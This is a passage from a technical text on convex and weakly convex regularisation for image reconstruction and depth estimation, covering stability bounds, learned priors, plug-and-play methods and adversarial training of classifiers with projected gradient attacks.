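All three problems are convex, so an optimiser can find these results from any starting point. *Generalized Methods and Solvers for Noise Removal from Piecewise Constant Signals*, a 2010 paper, shows that the last one is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

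### The stability guarantee

With a squared data term and any convex prior, the estimate changes by no more than the measurements do. To see why, let x₁ and x₂ minimise ½‖x − y‖² + λR(x) for two measured maps y₁ and y₂. At a minimum, the pull of the data balances the slope of the prior, so y₁ − x₁ is a slope of λR at x₁, and y₂ − x₂ is a slope at x₂. (At a kink, where a convex function has several slopes, it is one of them.) The slope of a convex function of one variable never decreases. The equivalent in many dimensions is

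(x₁ − x₂)·[(y₁ − x₁) − (y₂ − x₂)] ≥ 0

Moving the terms in x to the other side gives

‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≤ (x₁ − x₂)·(y₁ − y₂)

The right-hand side is at most ‖x₁ − x₂‖·‖y₁ − y₂‖, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Dividing both sides by ‖x₁ − x₂‖ leaves

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖

The whole procedure therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the Euclidean norm, whatever the prior weight. This bound holds for every pair of inputs, so it also covers adversarial changes. But it limits only the Euclidean norm of the output change, not the change at each pixel. Shifting each of 10,000 depth readings by 0.03 metres gives an input change with a norm of 3 metres, and the bound alone does not rule out an error of 3 metres at a single pixel.

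*A Neural-Network-Based Convex Regularizer for Inverse Problems* (Goujon, Neumayer and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for indirect measurements y = Hx + noise, where H is a known matrix: ‖Hx₁ − Hx₂‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖, where x₁ and x₂ are the reconstructions from y₁ and y₂. This limits the change in the predicted measurements but not always the change in x. For example, if a depth sensor returns nothing at half the pixels, H selects the other half, and the bound does not limit changes in x at the missing pixels.

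### Why stability does not reject outliers

The signal (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) differs from a signal of zeros by 10. With total variation and a squared data term, the two outputs differ by about 8.1, which is less than 10, so the guarantee holds even though the outlier keeps 80% of its height. Lowering the spike reduces the prior's penalty by 2 per unit, one for each neighbour. The squared data term increases faster the further the spike is lowered, and its rate of increase reaches 2 at a height of 8, where the spike stops shrinking. By the same calculation, a spike of 1,000 would only be reduced to 998.

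A larger prior weight λ spreads the error out instead of removing it. When λ is 4 or more, all five outputs equal 2, the mean of the signal.

The absolute data term pulls with a strength of 1 at any distance, which is less than 2, so the spike disappears whatever its height. *Exact solutions of infinite dimensional total-variation regularized problems* (2017) gives an example in which total variation with this data term recovers a signal exactly from measurements corrupted by impulsive noise.

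The drawback of this robustness is that the stability bound no longer holds. For example, in a long row of zeros with two adjacent values of 10 and λ = 1.4, keeping the pair adds 2 × 1.4 × 10 = 28 to the prior term, while removing it adds 20 to the data term, so the output is zero everywhere. If a third adjacent value also becomes 10, removing the group would add 30, while keeping it would still add 28, so the output keeps all three. The input has changed by 10 in the Euclidean norm and the output by 17.3.

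In *Aspects of Total Variation Regularized L1 Function Approximation*, Chan and Esedoḡlu derive the same effect for a bright disc on a dark background. The absolute data term removes the disc if its radius is below 2λ and leaves it untouched if the radius is above 2λ. At exactly 2λ, the solution is not unique. A tiny change in radius can therefore make the whole disc appear or vanish. The squared data term avoids this jump, but it lowers the contrast of every disc, even when there is no noise.

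Both problems are convex, so convexity alone does not explain the difference in stability. The proof also requires the squared data term, which is the one sensitive to outliers.

### Optical flow and the limits of linearisation

Horn and Schunck assumed that a moving point keeps its brightness. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical motion at a pixel, the second frame at (x + u, y + v) should match the first frame at (x, y). Brightness can vary in any way across an image, so the squared mismatch is usually not convex in u and v. For small motions, a linear approximation gives

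Iₓu + I_yv + I_t = 0

where Iₓ, I_y and I_t are the rates at which brightness changes across the image, down it and over time. The squared error of this equation is convex in u and v, and so is the quadratic prior.

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. If a striped surface slides along its stripes, for example, the image does not change at all. The prior supplies the missing information from neighbouring pixels. Horn and Schunck solve the problem by repeating an update at every pixel:

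u = ū − Iₓ(Iₓū + I_yv̄ + I_t)/(α² + Iₓ² + I_y²)

Here ū and v̄ are averages over neighbouring pixels, α² is the prior weight, and v has a matching update. In a uniform region, Iₓ and I_y are zero, so each pixel takes the average motion of its neighbours, and motion gradually fills in from the border.

The tests used synthetic images of 32 × 32 pixels with about 1% noise. For a pattern moving by about one pixel per frame, the velocity errors were around 10% after 32 iterations. For a rotating sphere and a rotating cylinder, the errors were largest at the outlines, where the true motion changes abruptly and violates the smoothness assumption.

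The linear approximation fails for large motions. Suppose the image is a sine wave that repeats every 8 pixels. A least-squares fit of the linear equation over whole periods then gives these estimates:

| True shift in pixels | Linear estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.90 |

Warping can correct the smaller errors. The algorithm shifts the second frame back by the current estimate, linearises again and adds the new estimate to the old one. The second round gives 1.96 for a true shift of 2, but for a true shift of 5, repeated warping ends at −3, where the waves line up again but the motion is wrong.

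Coarse-to-fine search starts on a blurred, smaller copy of the frames, where only large patterns remain. A wave that repeats every 64 pixels yields an estimate of 4.80 for the shift of 5, close enough for the fine pattern to correct the remaining error. However, small, fast-moving objects can disappear from the coarse copy. Lecture slides from Inria describe Horn and Schunck's method as working well for small displacements, and list large displacements as an open problem.

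Each round of warping solves a convex problem, but the sequence of rounds is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum. The stability bound of Goujon and colleagues does not apply even to a single round, because it assumes that the matrix H is fixed. Here H contains the brightness gradients Iₓ and I_y, which change with the image.

Stereo matching, which finds depth from two side-by-side cameras, has only one unknown per pixel, the horizontal shift called disparity. Chambolle and colleagues describe a way to solve such problems globally even when the data term is nonconvex. They introduce a variable for each pixel and each candidate disparity, so 10,000 pixels and 64 candidates give 640,000 unknowns. Each variable is 1 if the true disparity is larger than the candidate and 0 otherwise. The energy is convex in these variables, so letting them take any value between 0 and 1 makes the whole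 problem convex. Rounding the solution at a threshold then gives a global minimum of the original problem. In their stereo example, the quadratic prior oversmoothed the result and total variation performed well. A global minimum can still be unstable, because if two disparities match almost equally well, a tiny change in the image can switch the answer from one to the other.

### Smoothness penalties in network training

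Self-supervised depth and flow networks learn, as Monodepth2 does, by reconstructing one image from another. In a blank region such as a white wall, many different depths give the same reconstruction, so the training loss usually includes a smoothness penalty. *Unsupervised Learning of Monocular Depth Estimation and Visual Odometry* (2018) uses the edge-aware form

Σ |∂ₓd|·exp(−|∂ₓI|) + |∂_yd|·exp(−|∂_yI|)

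where d is the predicted inverse depth, I is the image, and ∂ₓ and ∂_y are differences between neighbouring pixels. This is total variation with a discount at image edges, on the assumption that depth tends to jump where colour does. Many versions multiply the image difference by a constant β, which sets how steep the discount is. *Two-in-One Depth* (2023) uses 2, for example. The penalty is still in use in *An active-learning framework for real-time depth perception from monocular vision streams* (2026), a system that applies it to regions with little texture.

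Monodepth2 divides the predicted inverse depth by its mean so that a network cannot lower the smoothness penalty by predicting smaller inverse depths everywhere. The baseline in *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (2023) also does this.

For a fixed image, the penalty is convex in the depth map but generally not in the network's weights. After training, the network computes its output directly. Jonschkowski, Stone and colleagues (2020) point out in *What Matters in Unsupervised Optical Flow* that this makes the network fast, because optimisation happens only during training.

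The stability bound no longer holds, for the same reason. Its proof relies on the balance between data and prior at the minimum, which a network's output for a new image need not satisfy. For example, a component could output a flat depth map whose depth in metres is 1,000 times the average brightness of the image. Its smoothness penalty would be zero for every image, but raising the average brightness by 0.01 would move the whole scene 10 metres farther away. The attack on Monodepth2 is a real example of this instability.

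Another design makes the minimisation the network's final layer. The earlier layers predict a rough depth map, and the final layer solves the convex problem for that map at run time. With a squared data term and a fixed prior, the bound holds for the final layer, so it cannot magnify a change in the rough map. The earlier layers can still magnify a change in the input, and if their Lipschitz constant is 1,000, the bound for the whole network is also 1,000.

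The bound fails for the layer itself if its edge weights come from the image. Suppose the rough depths are (0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10) and the prior weight is 15. An image edge at the jump reduces the penalty there to 5% of its full value, and the outputs are 0.25 on one side and 9.75 on the other. If an adversary erases the image edge, the full penalty applies and all six outputs become 5, even though the rough depths have not changed. With β = 150, the value that Jonschkowski and colleagues use for flow, an edge of 1% of the brightness range is enough to reduce the penalty to 5%.

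### How much the penalty contributes

Jonschkowski and colleagues trained a flow network with and without the smoothness penalty. The table gives the endpoint error, the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions. Flying Chairs and Sintel are synthetic datasets, and KITTI contains real driving scenes. Occlusion masking ignores pixels hidden in the other frame. Self-supervision gives the network a cropped image and trains it to reproduce the flow it estimated from the full one.

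| Other components | Smoothness penalty | Flying Chairs | Sintel Final | KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | 3.58 | 6.80 | 13.07 |
| None | yes | 2.84 | 5.19 | 11.37 |
| Occlusion masking | no | 3.28 | 5.85 | diverged |
| Occlusion masking | yes | 2.63 | 4.63 | 4.15 |
| Masking and self-supervision | no | 2.91 | 4.72 | 3.02 |
| Masking and self-supervision | yes | 2.55 | 4.18 | 2.94 |

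The penalty reduces the error in every row, but it matters less when the other components are present. In the full system, it lowers the error by 12% on Flying Chairs and 11% on Sintel Final. On KITTI, it lowers the error by 0.08, which is about the same as the standard deviation of 0.07 between training runs with different random seeds.

Most of the benefit of the smoothness penalty depends on weakening it at image edges. With a uniform penalty (β = 0), the full system has an error of 4.87 on Flying Chairs, 6.40 on Sintel Final and 3.86 on KITTI, all worse than with no penalty. On KITTI without masking or self-supervision, however, the uniform penalty does better than the edge-aware one, with an error of 4.15 compared with 11.41.

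For depth, *Unsupervised Learning of Geometry with Edge-aware Depth-Normal Consistency* (2017) also found that edge weighting helped, though less than forcing the depth map to agree with the predicted surface directions.

The loss may limit accuracy more than the training does. On Sintel Final, the smoothness penalty is 0.063 for the true flow and 0.045 for the network's prediction. With the reconstruction term added, the totals are 2.217 and 2.136. Because the prediction already has a lower loss than the true flow, a better optimiser would not necessarily make it more accurate.

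### Choosing the terms and recognising their faults

If the measurements contain only moderate noise, the squared data term is the better choice because the stability bound applies to it. If some measurements are grossly wrong, the absolute data term removes them, provided they are isolated. In a row of pixels, it removes groups narrower than 2λ and keeps wider ones, so a large patch of bad measurements remains.

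The prior can also remove small or thin real objects. With the prior weight λ = 2, a long pole 3 pixels wide disappears from the depth map, and so does a round sign 7 pixels across. To keep a 3-pixel pole, λ must be below 1.5. If thin objects go missing, λ is the first thing to check. A user can change it at any time if the minimisation runs on each new image, but changing it in a training penalty requires retraining the network.

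Total variation produces staircase artefacts on sloping surfaces. With a squared data term and λ = 3, the ramp (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) becomes (2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3), so a slanted wall looks like two flat panels. A second-order prior, which penalises changes in slope, leaves the ramp unchanged. For stereo, Chambolle and colleagues suggest applying the Huber function to the differences between neighbours.

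Whether the penalty is first-order or second-order also matters in training. In the full system of Jonschkowski and colleagues, a first-order penalty with weight 4 raised the KITTI error from 2.92 to 5.39, while a second-order penalty with weight 2 left it almost unchanged at 2.93. This is probably because the road in front of a moving car produces motion that increases steadily towards the camera. On Flying Chairs, the first-order penalty was better, lowering the error from 2.92 to 2.60 at weight 4, but at weight 16 the error rose to 3.68.

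Depth bleeds across an object's outline if the image has no clear edge there. For example, a grey car in front of a grey wall gets the full penalty at its outline, so the car's depth blends into the wall's. On a patterned carpet, the many colour edges nearly remove the penalty, so noise in the depth remains. Raising β reduces bleeding at faint edges but leaves more noise on patterned surfaces. Outlines cover only a small part of an image, so the average error can be low even when every outline is wrong. Measuring the error separately in a narrow band around object boundaries reveals the bleeding.

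## Learning the prior from data without losing stability

Total variation favours images made of flat patches, so it tends to erase the texture of grass or fabric along with the noise. A learned prior takes its assumptions from example images instead. The estimate still minimises an energy,

½‖Hx − y‖² + λR(x)

but R is now a trained function. In denoising, H leaves the image unchanged and y is the noisy image. In computed tomography (CT), H adds up the densities along each X-ray. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), it keeps only part of the image's Fourier transform.

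Any network could serve as R, but the stability proof in the previous section requires R to be convex. Restricting the network's form to make R convex keeps the proof valid but somewhat reduces image quality. The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the squared brightness range to the mean squared error. A gain of 1 decibel (dB) reduces the squared error by about 21%, and a gain of 3 dB reduces it by about half.

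### Networks that are convex in their input

Mukherjee, Dittmer and colleagues (2020), in *Learned convex regularizers for inverse problems*, use an input-convex network as R. Each layer computes

φ(Bz + Wx + b)

where x is the image, z is the output of the previous layer, and φ is a convex function that never decreases. The weights in W can have any sign, but those in B must not be negative. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is φ of a convex function. The output is therefore convex in x however many layers there are.

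For example, let φ(t) = max(t, 0). A first layer can compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which sum to |x|. A second layer with weights of 1 and b = −1 gives max(|x| − 1, 0), which is convex. With weights of −1 and b = 1, it gives max(1 − |x|, 0), a tent shape that is not convex.

The training method is called adversarial regularisation, but it does not involve adversarial attacks on the network. It lowers R on clean images and raises it on crude reconstructions made without a prior, while a penalty keeps the slope of R close to 1. After each update, the algorithm sets any negative weights in B to zero. The clean images and the crude reconstructions do not have to show the same scenes. In a CT test, training on matched pairs gave 31.90 dB and training on unmatched images gave 31.83 dB.

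Mukherjee and colleagues also add ρ₀‖x‖² to R, which makes the minimum unique. In their version of the energy, which omits the factor ½, changing the measurements by δ moves the reconstruction by at most βδ/(λρ₀), where β is the largest factor by which H can stretch an image. This bound covers the whole image, including parts that H does not measure, but it can be loose. If β is 1 and λρ₀ is 0.01, it allows the reconstruction to move by 100δ.

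They also prove that if λ goes to zero more slowly than the noise, the reconstruction approaches the image with the lowest R among all those that match the clean measurements. The reconstruction therefore approaches the true image only if no other matching image has a lower R.

Convexity makes such a ranking difficult. The average of two sharp photographs is a double exposure, but a convex R cannot give it a higher penalty than the average of the two originals' penalties. *Weakly Convex Regularisers for Inverse Problems* (Shumaylov, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with points on a double spiral. An input-convex network failed to learn the distance to the spiral, because a convex function that is zero on the arms cannot be positive between them.

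### Sums of convex ridge functions

Goujon and colleagues use a much simpler convex prior,

R(x) = Σ ψᵢ(wᵢ·x)

Each wᵢ is a small filter at one position in the image, and the profile ψᵢ penalises its response. Each term is a ridge function, so it varies in only one direction. If the filters take differences between neighbouring pixels and every profile is the absolute value, the sum is a form of total variation.

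The derivative σ = ψ′ determines how strongly a filter response affects the image, like the influence of a robust loss. The profile ψ is convex exactly when σ never decreases. Goujon and colleagues make σ linear between 21 equally spaced points and flatten any piece where the trained values would decrease. They also fix σ(0) = 0, so every profile has a minimum, and prove that the energy then has a minimiser even if H loses information.

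Training runs a few steps of gradient descent on the denoising energy, compares the result with the clean image, and adjusts the filters and profiles. This takes a few minutes on 238,400 small patches from 400 photographs. The same prior works for CT and MRI once two parameters, its strength and scale, are tuned.

Replacing the learned σ with the standard ReLU, max(t, 0), lowered the denoising score from 28.12 to 26.75 dB, below the 27.48 dB of total variation. Goujon and colleagues prove that ReLUs in this architecture cannot approximate every influence that rises and then levels off, as Huber's does.

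A denoiser with a convex prior cannot move two images further apart, as the previous section showed, and this limits its accuracy whatever profiles are chosen. Suppose two clean images are 10 apart and noise brings them to within 8 of each other. The denoised images are then at most 8 apart, so their errors add up to at least 2.

### Allowing a limited amount of nonconvexity

A function R is weakly convex if R(x) + (r/2)‖x‖² is convex for some number r. For a smooth function of one variable, this means the second derivative never falls below −r. The smallest such r is the convexity deficit.

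The stability proof for denoising needs only one change. Let x₁ and x₂ be the outputs for y₁ and y₂, with the prior weight λ absorbed into R. As before, yᵢ − xᵢ is a slope of R at xᵢ. For a convex R, the product below could not be negative, but now it can fall as low as

(x₁ − x₂)·[(y₁ − x₁) − (y₂ − x₂)] ≥ −r‖x₁ − x₂‖²

Moving the terms in x to one side gives

(1 − r)‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≤ (x₁ − x₂)·(y₁ − y₂)

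The last step is the same as for a convex prior, so for r below 1,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖/(1 − r)

The denoiser can therefore magnify a change by a factor of at most 2 when r = 0.5 and at most 10 when r = 0.9. At r = 1, the data term exactly cancels the deficit, so the problem is still convex but the bound is no longer finite.

In an example with a single reading y, the penalty rises as 10|x| − rx²/2 until |x| = 10/r and is constant beyond that point.

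| Convexity deficit r | Output for y = 9 | y = 11 | y = 15 | y = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 15 | 30 |

The convex penalty subtracts 10 from every large reading, while the other two leave a reading of 30 unchanged. At r = 0.5, the output rises twice as fast as the input between 10 and 20, as the bound allows. At r = 1, the output jumps from 0 to 10 when the reading passes 10, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the output by 10.

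In *Learning Weakly Convex Regularizers for Convergent Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, Goujon, Neumayer and Unser (2023) apply this idea to ridge functions. They write σ as the difference of two increasing functions, limit the slope of the subtracted one to 1, and rescale the filters so that together they cannot stretch an image. The slope limit and the rescaling keep r at or below 1. Training solves each denoising problem almost exactly before adjusting the prior, and takes less than two hours on one graphics processor.

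The trained σ rises for small filter responses and is almost zero for large ones, so the network has learned a redescending influence function. This preserves the contrast of strong edges, which a convex prior would keep reducing. The slope of σ also reaches the limit of −1, so the constraints guarantee a convex denoising problem but not a finite Lipschitz constant for the denoiser. Multiplying R by 0.9 would guarantee a constant of at most 10 but weaken the prior.

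The table gives scores in decibels on 68 photographs at three noise levels. BM3D is a classical denoiser that groups similar patches and filters them together, and it had been a standard benchmark for nearly 15 years. Prox-DRUNet is a deep network with about 17 million weights, and it satisfies the conditions for a convex problem only approximately.

| Denoiser | Problem convex | Noise 5/255 | 15/255 | 25/255 |
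| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | yes | 36.41 | 29.90 | 27.48 |
| Convex ridges | yes | 36.96 | 30.55 | 28.11 |
| Total variation with weakly convex profiles | yes | 36.53 | 29.92 | 27.49 |
| Weakly convex ridges | yes | 37.68 | 31.22 | 28.69 |
| BM3D | no | 37.54 | 31.11 | 28.60 |
| Prox-DRUNet | approximately | 37.98 | 31.70 | 29.18 |

The weakly convex ridges beat BM3D by about 0.1 dB at every noise level. Goujon and colleagues believe this is the first method that minimises a convex energy to do so. Moving from convex to weakly convex ridges adds 0.58 to 0.72 dB, but the same change adds almost nothing to total variation, so the extra freedom is useful only with learned filters. An older ridge model with unconstrained profiles scored 31.22 and 28.70 dB at the two higher noise levels. Keeping the denoising problem convex therefore does not seem to reduce performance for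 this type of prior.

Weak convexity may not be necessary. Neumayer and Altekrüger (2025), in *Stability of Data-Dependent Ridge-Regularization for Inverse Problems*, use a network to reduce the penalty locally, depending on the measurements. With this addition, convex and weakly convex ridges denoised about equally well, and both did far better than weakly convex ridges without it. The stability proofs are stronger for convex ridges, but when the local penalty strength depends on the measurements, even convex ridges have only a local Lipschitz guarantee. The erased image edge in the previous section shows how such weights can change the output.

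### When measurements are missing

In CT and MRI, the data term may not cancel the convexity deficit. The curvature of the data term along a unit vector v is ‖Hv‖², and the energy is guaranteed to be convex if this is at least λr for every v. If some change to the image has no effect on the measurements, the curvature in that direction is zero and the condition fails for any positive λr. Such changes always exist when there are fewer measurements than pixels, as in one of the CT tests below, which has 80,000 measurements for 262,144 pixels.

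One can then prove only that an optimiser reaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Goujon and colleagues prove this for their accelerated gradient method, assuming its iterates stay bounded. In their experiments, the starting point did not affect the result, though the proof does not guarantee this.

*Provably Convergent Data-Driven Convex-Nonconvex Regularization* (Shumaylov, Budd and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by splitting the prior into a convex function of the image x and a weakly convex function of the predicted measurements Hx. The data term has curvature 1 in Hx, so the energy is convex for any H whenever λr is at most 1. The nonconvex part cannot affect anything that H does not measure.

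They also show that a ReLU network is weakly convex only if it is convex. Such a network is piecewise linear, and adding a multiple of x² cannot make it convex at a downward kink like the one in −|x|. They therefore build their weakly convex network by feeding the output of a smooth network into an input-convex one.

Critical points also need their own stability theory. Shumaylov and colleagues give the example R(x) = |x| + cos x with no useful measurements. The slope is zero at π/2, π/2 + 2π, π/2 + 4π, …, so an algorithm that returns critical points could give arbitrarily large answers for the same data. Their 2024 paper proves that adding a small multiple of ‖x‖² to a weakly convex prior with bounded slope prevents this. If the measurements then converge, the critical points have a subsequence that converges to a critical point for the limiting measurements. This is much weaker than a Lipschitz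 bound, because two nearly identical sets of measurements can still lead to different critical points, and the theorem does not bound the difference.

### A trained denoiser inside the optimiser

Many algorithms for minimising the energy alternate between a gradient step on the data term and a denoising step for the prior. Plug-and-play methods replace the second step with a trained denoiser D and repeat

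x ← D(x − sHᵀ(Hx − y))

where s is the step size. There may no longer be any energy that the iteration minimises, so convergence needs a separate argument. Goujon and colleagues list three sufficient conditions. The step size must be below 2 divided by the square of the largest factor by which H stretches an image, the iteration must have a fixed point, and D must be averaged. An averaged denoiser is a mixture βN + (1 − β)I, where I returns the image unchanged, N has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and β lies strictly between 0 and 1.

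A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself guarantee that the iteration converges. For example, if D(x) = −x and there are no data, an iteration started at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Averaging D with the identity makes the iteration reach 0 in one step. When β is at most ½, the reconstruction also satisfies the same bound on predicted measurements as one obtained with a convex prior.

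This condition severely limits a deep network. The usual method of enforcing it limits the Lipschitz constant of every layer. The product of these limits is a loose bound on the constant of the whole network, so the method restricts the network more than the condition requires. Goujon and colleagues trained an averaged network with 260,225 weights. At noise level 25/255, it scored 27.69 dB in denoising, only 0.21 dB above total variation and 0.42 dB below their convex ridges.

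They also compared plug-and-play methods on knee MRI with a quarter of the usual measurements. The averaged network scored 31.37 dB, total variation 32.44, the convex ridges 33.99, and DnCNN, a popular denoiser that does not meet the condition, 35.24. But with half the usual measurements, the convex ridges scored 40.95 dB and DnCNN 40.52.

Many researchers restrict only the denoiser's correction, D(x) − x. This guarantees convergence if H is invertible, but not when measurements are missing. The theory behind Prox-DRUNet similarly requires the correction to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, but training only penalises violations at sampled images. Goujon and colleagues measured local values of up to 1.18 on noisy photographs and 1.69 on random images, so the trained network does not meet the condition.

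### Decibels with and without a guarantee

Unrolled networks run a fixed number of optimiser steps and train the operations inside them. Other end-to-end networks start from a crude reconstruction and clean it up in a single pass. Neither kind has to minimise anything at run time, so none of the proofs above apply.

The table's first two score columns come from Goujon and colleagues, and the last two from Shumaylov and colleagues. Their set-ups differ, so scores are comparable only within a column. Learned primal-dual is an unrolled network, and the U-Net cleans up a crude reconstruction.

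| Method | Proven result of the optimisation | MRI | CT, 200 angles | CT, 350 angles | CT, 60° missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | Global minimum | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.76 | 25.68 |
| Input-convex network | Global minimum | – | 32.17 | 34.58 | 26.45 |
| Convex ridges | Global minimum | 33.14 | 32.87 | – | – |
| Weakly convex ridges | Critical point | 34.55 | 34.06 | – | – |
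| Weakly convex network, primal-dual solver | Critical point | – | – | 37.00 | 24.33 |
| Weakly convex network, subgradient solver | Critical point | – | – | 36.53 | 26.72 |
| Unrestricted network as prior | None | – | 33.62 | 36.41 | 23.65 |
| Prox-DRUNet | None, condition violated | 35.09 | 34.20 | – | – |
| U-Net | None | – | – | 37.11 | 29.11 |
| Learned primal-dual | None | – | – | 37.49 | 28.95 |

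Dropping the requirement of a global minimum improves reconstruction with ridge priors by 1.4 dB in MRI and 1.2 dB in CT. Switching to Prox-DRUNet, which also gives up the remaining guarantee, adds another 0.5 dB in MRI and 0.1 dB in CT. The ridge priors were trained only on ordinary photographs and have roughly a thousandth as many weights as Prox-DRUNet.

The last column is the hardest test, because a whole range of X-ray directions is missing. The unrestricted prior does worse there than total variation, and requiring convexity improves its score by 2.8 dB. The two solvers for the weakly convex network differ by 2.4 dB, which shows the practical value of having a single minimum, since every solver that converges then returns the same image. The end-to-end networks are still more than 2 dB ahead of every prior, but they were trained on matched pairs of measurements and images for this scanner,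 so the guarantee alone does not explain the gap.

### Are end-to-end reconstruction networks unstable?

In 2020, Antun, Renna and colleagues reported in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* that tiny perturbations caused severe artefacts in the output of MRI and CT networks. Small structural changes, such as a tumour, could also fail to appear in the reconstruction, and taking more measurements sometimes made it worse. Goujon and colleagues also list serious stability problems among the risks of end-to-end learning.

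Genzel, Macdonald and März disagreed in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* They searched for the most damaging perturbations of the measurements and used total variation as a robust reference. Standard end-to-end networks proved resilient without any special defence. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel found in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* that attacks also harmed classical methods that require no training. They concluded that the networks produced better images without losing robustness.

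These replies make it hard to argue that trained networks are always more fragile than classical methods. But their evidence comes from attacks, which cannot rule out a worse perturbation than the ones found.

Any method that is accurate enough must be somewhat unstable. Suppose two scenes differ by 5 in the Euclidean norm but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A method that recovers both scenes exactly must turn a change of 0.01 into a change of 5, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 500. A method with a smaller constant must get at least one scene wrong. This trade-off applies to total variation as much as to a network, and Gottschling, Antun and colleagues develop it in *The Troublesome Kernel*. Comparing the stability of two methods therefore makes sense only alongside their accuracy on the same scenes.

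### Structures that are not in the scene

If two different scenes produce identical measurements, every method returns the same image for both, and that image is wrong for at least one of them. The prior determines which image the method returns, but a proof of existence, stability or convergence does not show whether that image is correct.

In the CT test with 200 angles, Prox-DRUNet produced an elongated structure that was absent from the true image and from every other reconstruction. Goujon and colleagues observed that Prox-DRUNet's images always looked remarkably realistic but were more prone to such false structures. Their own prior sometimes smoothed away background detail, which is a less misleading error.

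An invented detail like this barely changes an average score. For example, a false bar that covers 100 of the 262,144 pixels and is wrong by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 would lower an image's score of 34.20 dB by 0.17 dB.

Checking the image against the measurements can reveal a false structure only if that structure would have changed them. A false structure in a direction that H does not measure leaves ‖Hx − y‖ unchanged. Comparing the image with a second reconstruction that uses a convex prior also helps, because a structure that appears in only one of the two images probably comes from that image's prior. Only further measurements, for example from the missing angles, can confirm whether the structure is real.

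## Training a classifier against adversarial perturbations and measuring the result

The stability bounds for denoising do not apply to a classifier, because it does not minimise an energy at run time. The usual way to make a classifier stable is to train it on adversarially perturbed images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this adversarial training as a minimisation over the weights θ of a maximum over the perturbation δ:

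min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, and the average is taken over the labelled images. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

For a linear classifier, adversarial training is a convex problem. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x. The worst perturbation in the max norm lowers y(w·x) by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the 10,000-pixel example. The logistic loss is convex in w for each fixed perturbation, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst-case loss is also convex in w. A deep network has neither this convexity nor an exact expression for the effect of the worst perturbation, because L is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ.

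### One training step

The standard attack is projected gradient ascent on the loss. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, because it descends on the negative loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 in the max norm and seven attack steps of 2/255. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and change every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
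2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Raise each pixel by 2/255 if its derivative is positive and lower it by 2/255 if it is negative.
3. Move any pixel that is now more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original labels, and update the weights.

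On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103. If its derivative stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the now-common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

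The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes less computation than PGD because it moves every pixel by the whole budget in one step. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large budgets, networks trained on this attack overfit to it and had no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD can also fail if the network is small. Some of their small networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

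### What an approximate maximum leaves open

PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, the highest loss in the norm ball, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. A cross-entropy below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the correct class has a probability above one half. If the true maximum is 0.5, the network therefore labels every image in the ball correctly. But PGD may find a highest loss of 0.5 when the true maximum is 3.

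The weight update also relies on the exact maximum. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss, provided the loss is continuously differentiable and the maximiser is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds, because ReLU units and max-pooling have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximiser.

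Suppose a weight θ is 0 and two perturbations give losses of 1 + θ and 1.1 − θ. The second is worse, but if PGD finds the first, training lowers θ, say to −0.1. The loss PGD finds then falls from 1.0 to 0.9, while the worst-case loss rises from 1.1 to 1.2.

The case for PGD is therefore experimental. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, starting from 100,000 random points for each image. The attacks ended at many points far apart in the ball, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. The loss dips between two such end points, so the problem is nonconcave. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. Random restarts would probably miss a maximum that attracts very few starting points.

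Later theory has not solved this problem. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out that projected gradient ascent can stop at a saddle point rather than a maximum. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) analyses the convergence of a robust training method, but assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation.

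### A case where the inner problem is concave

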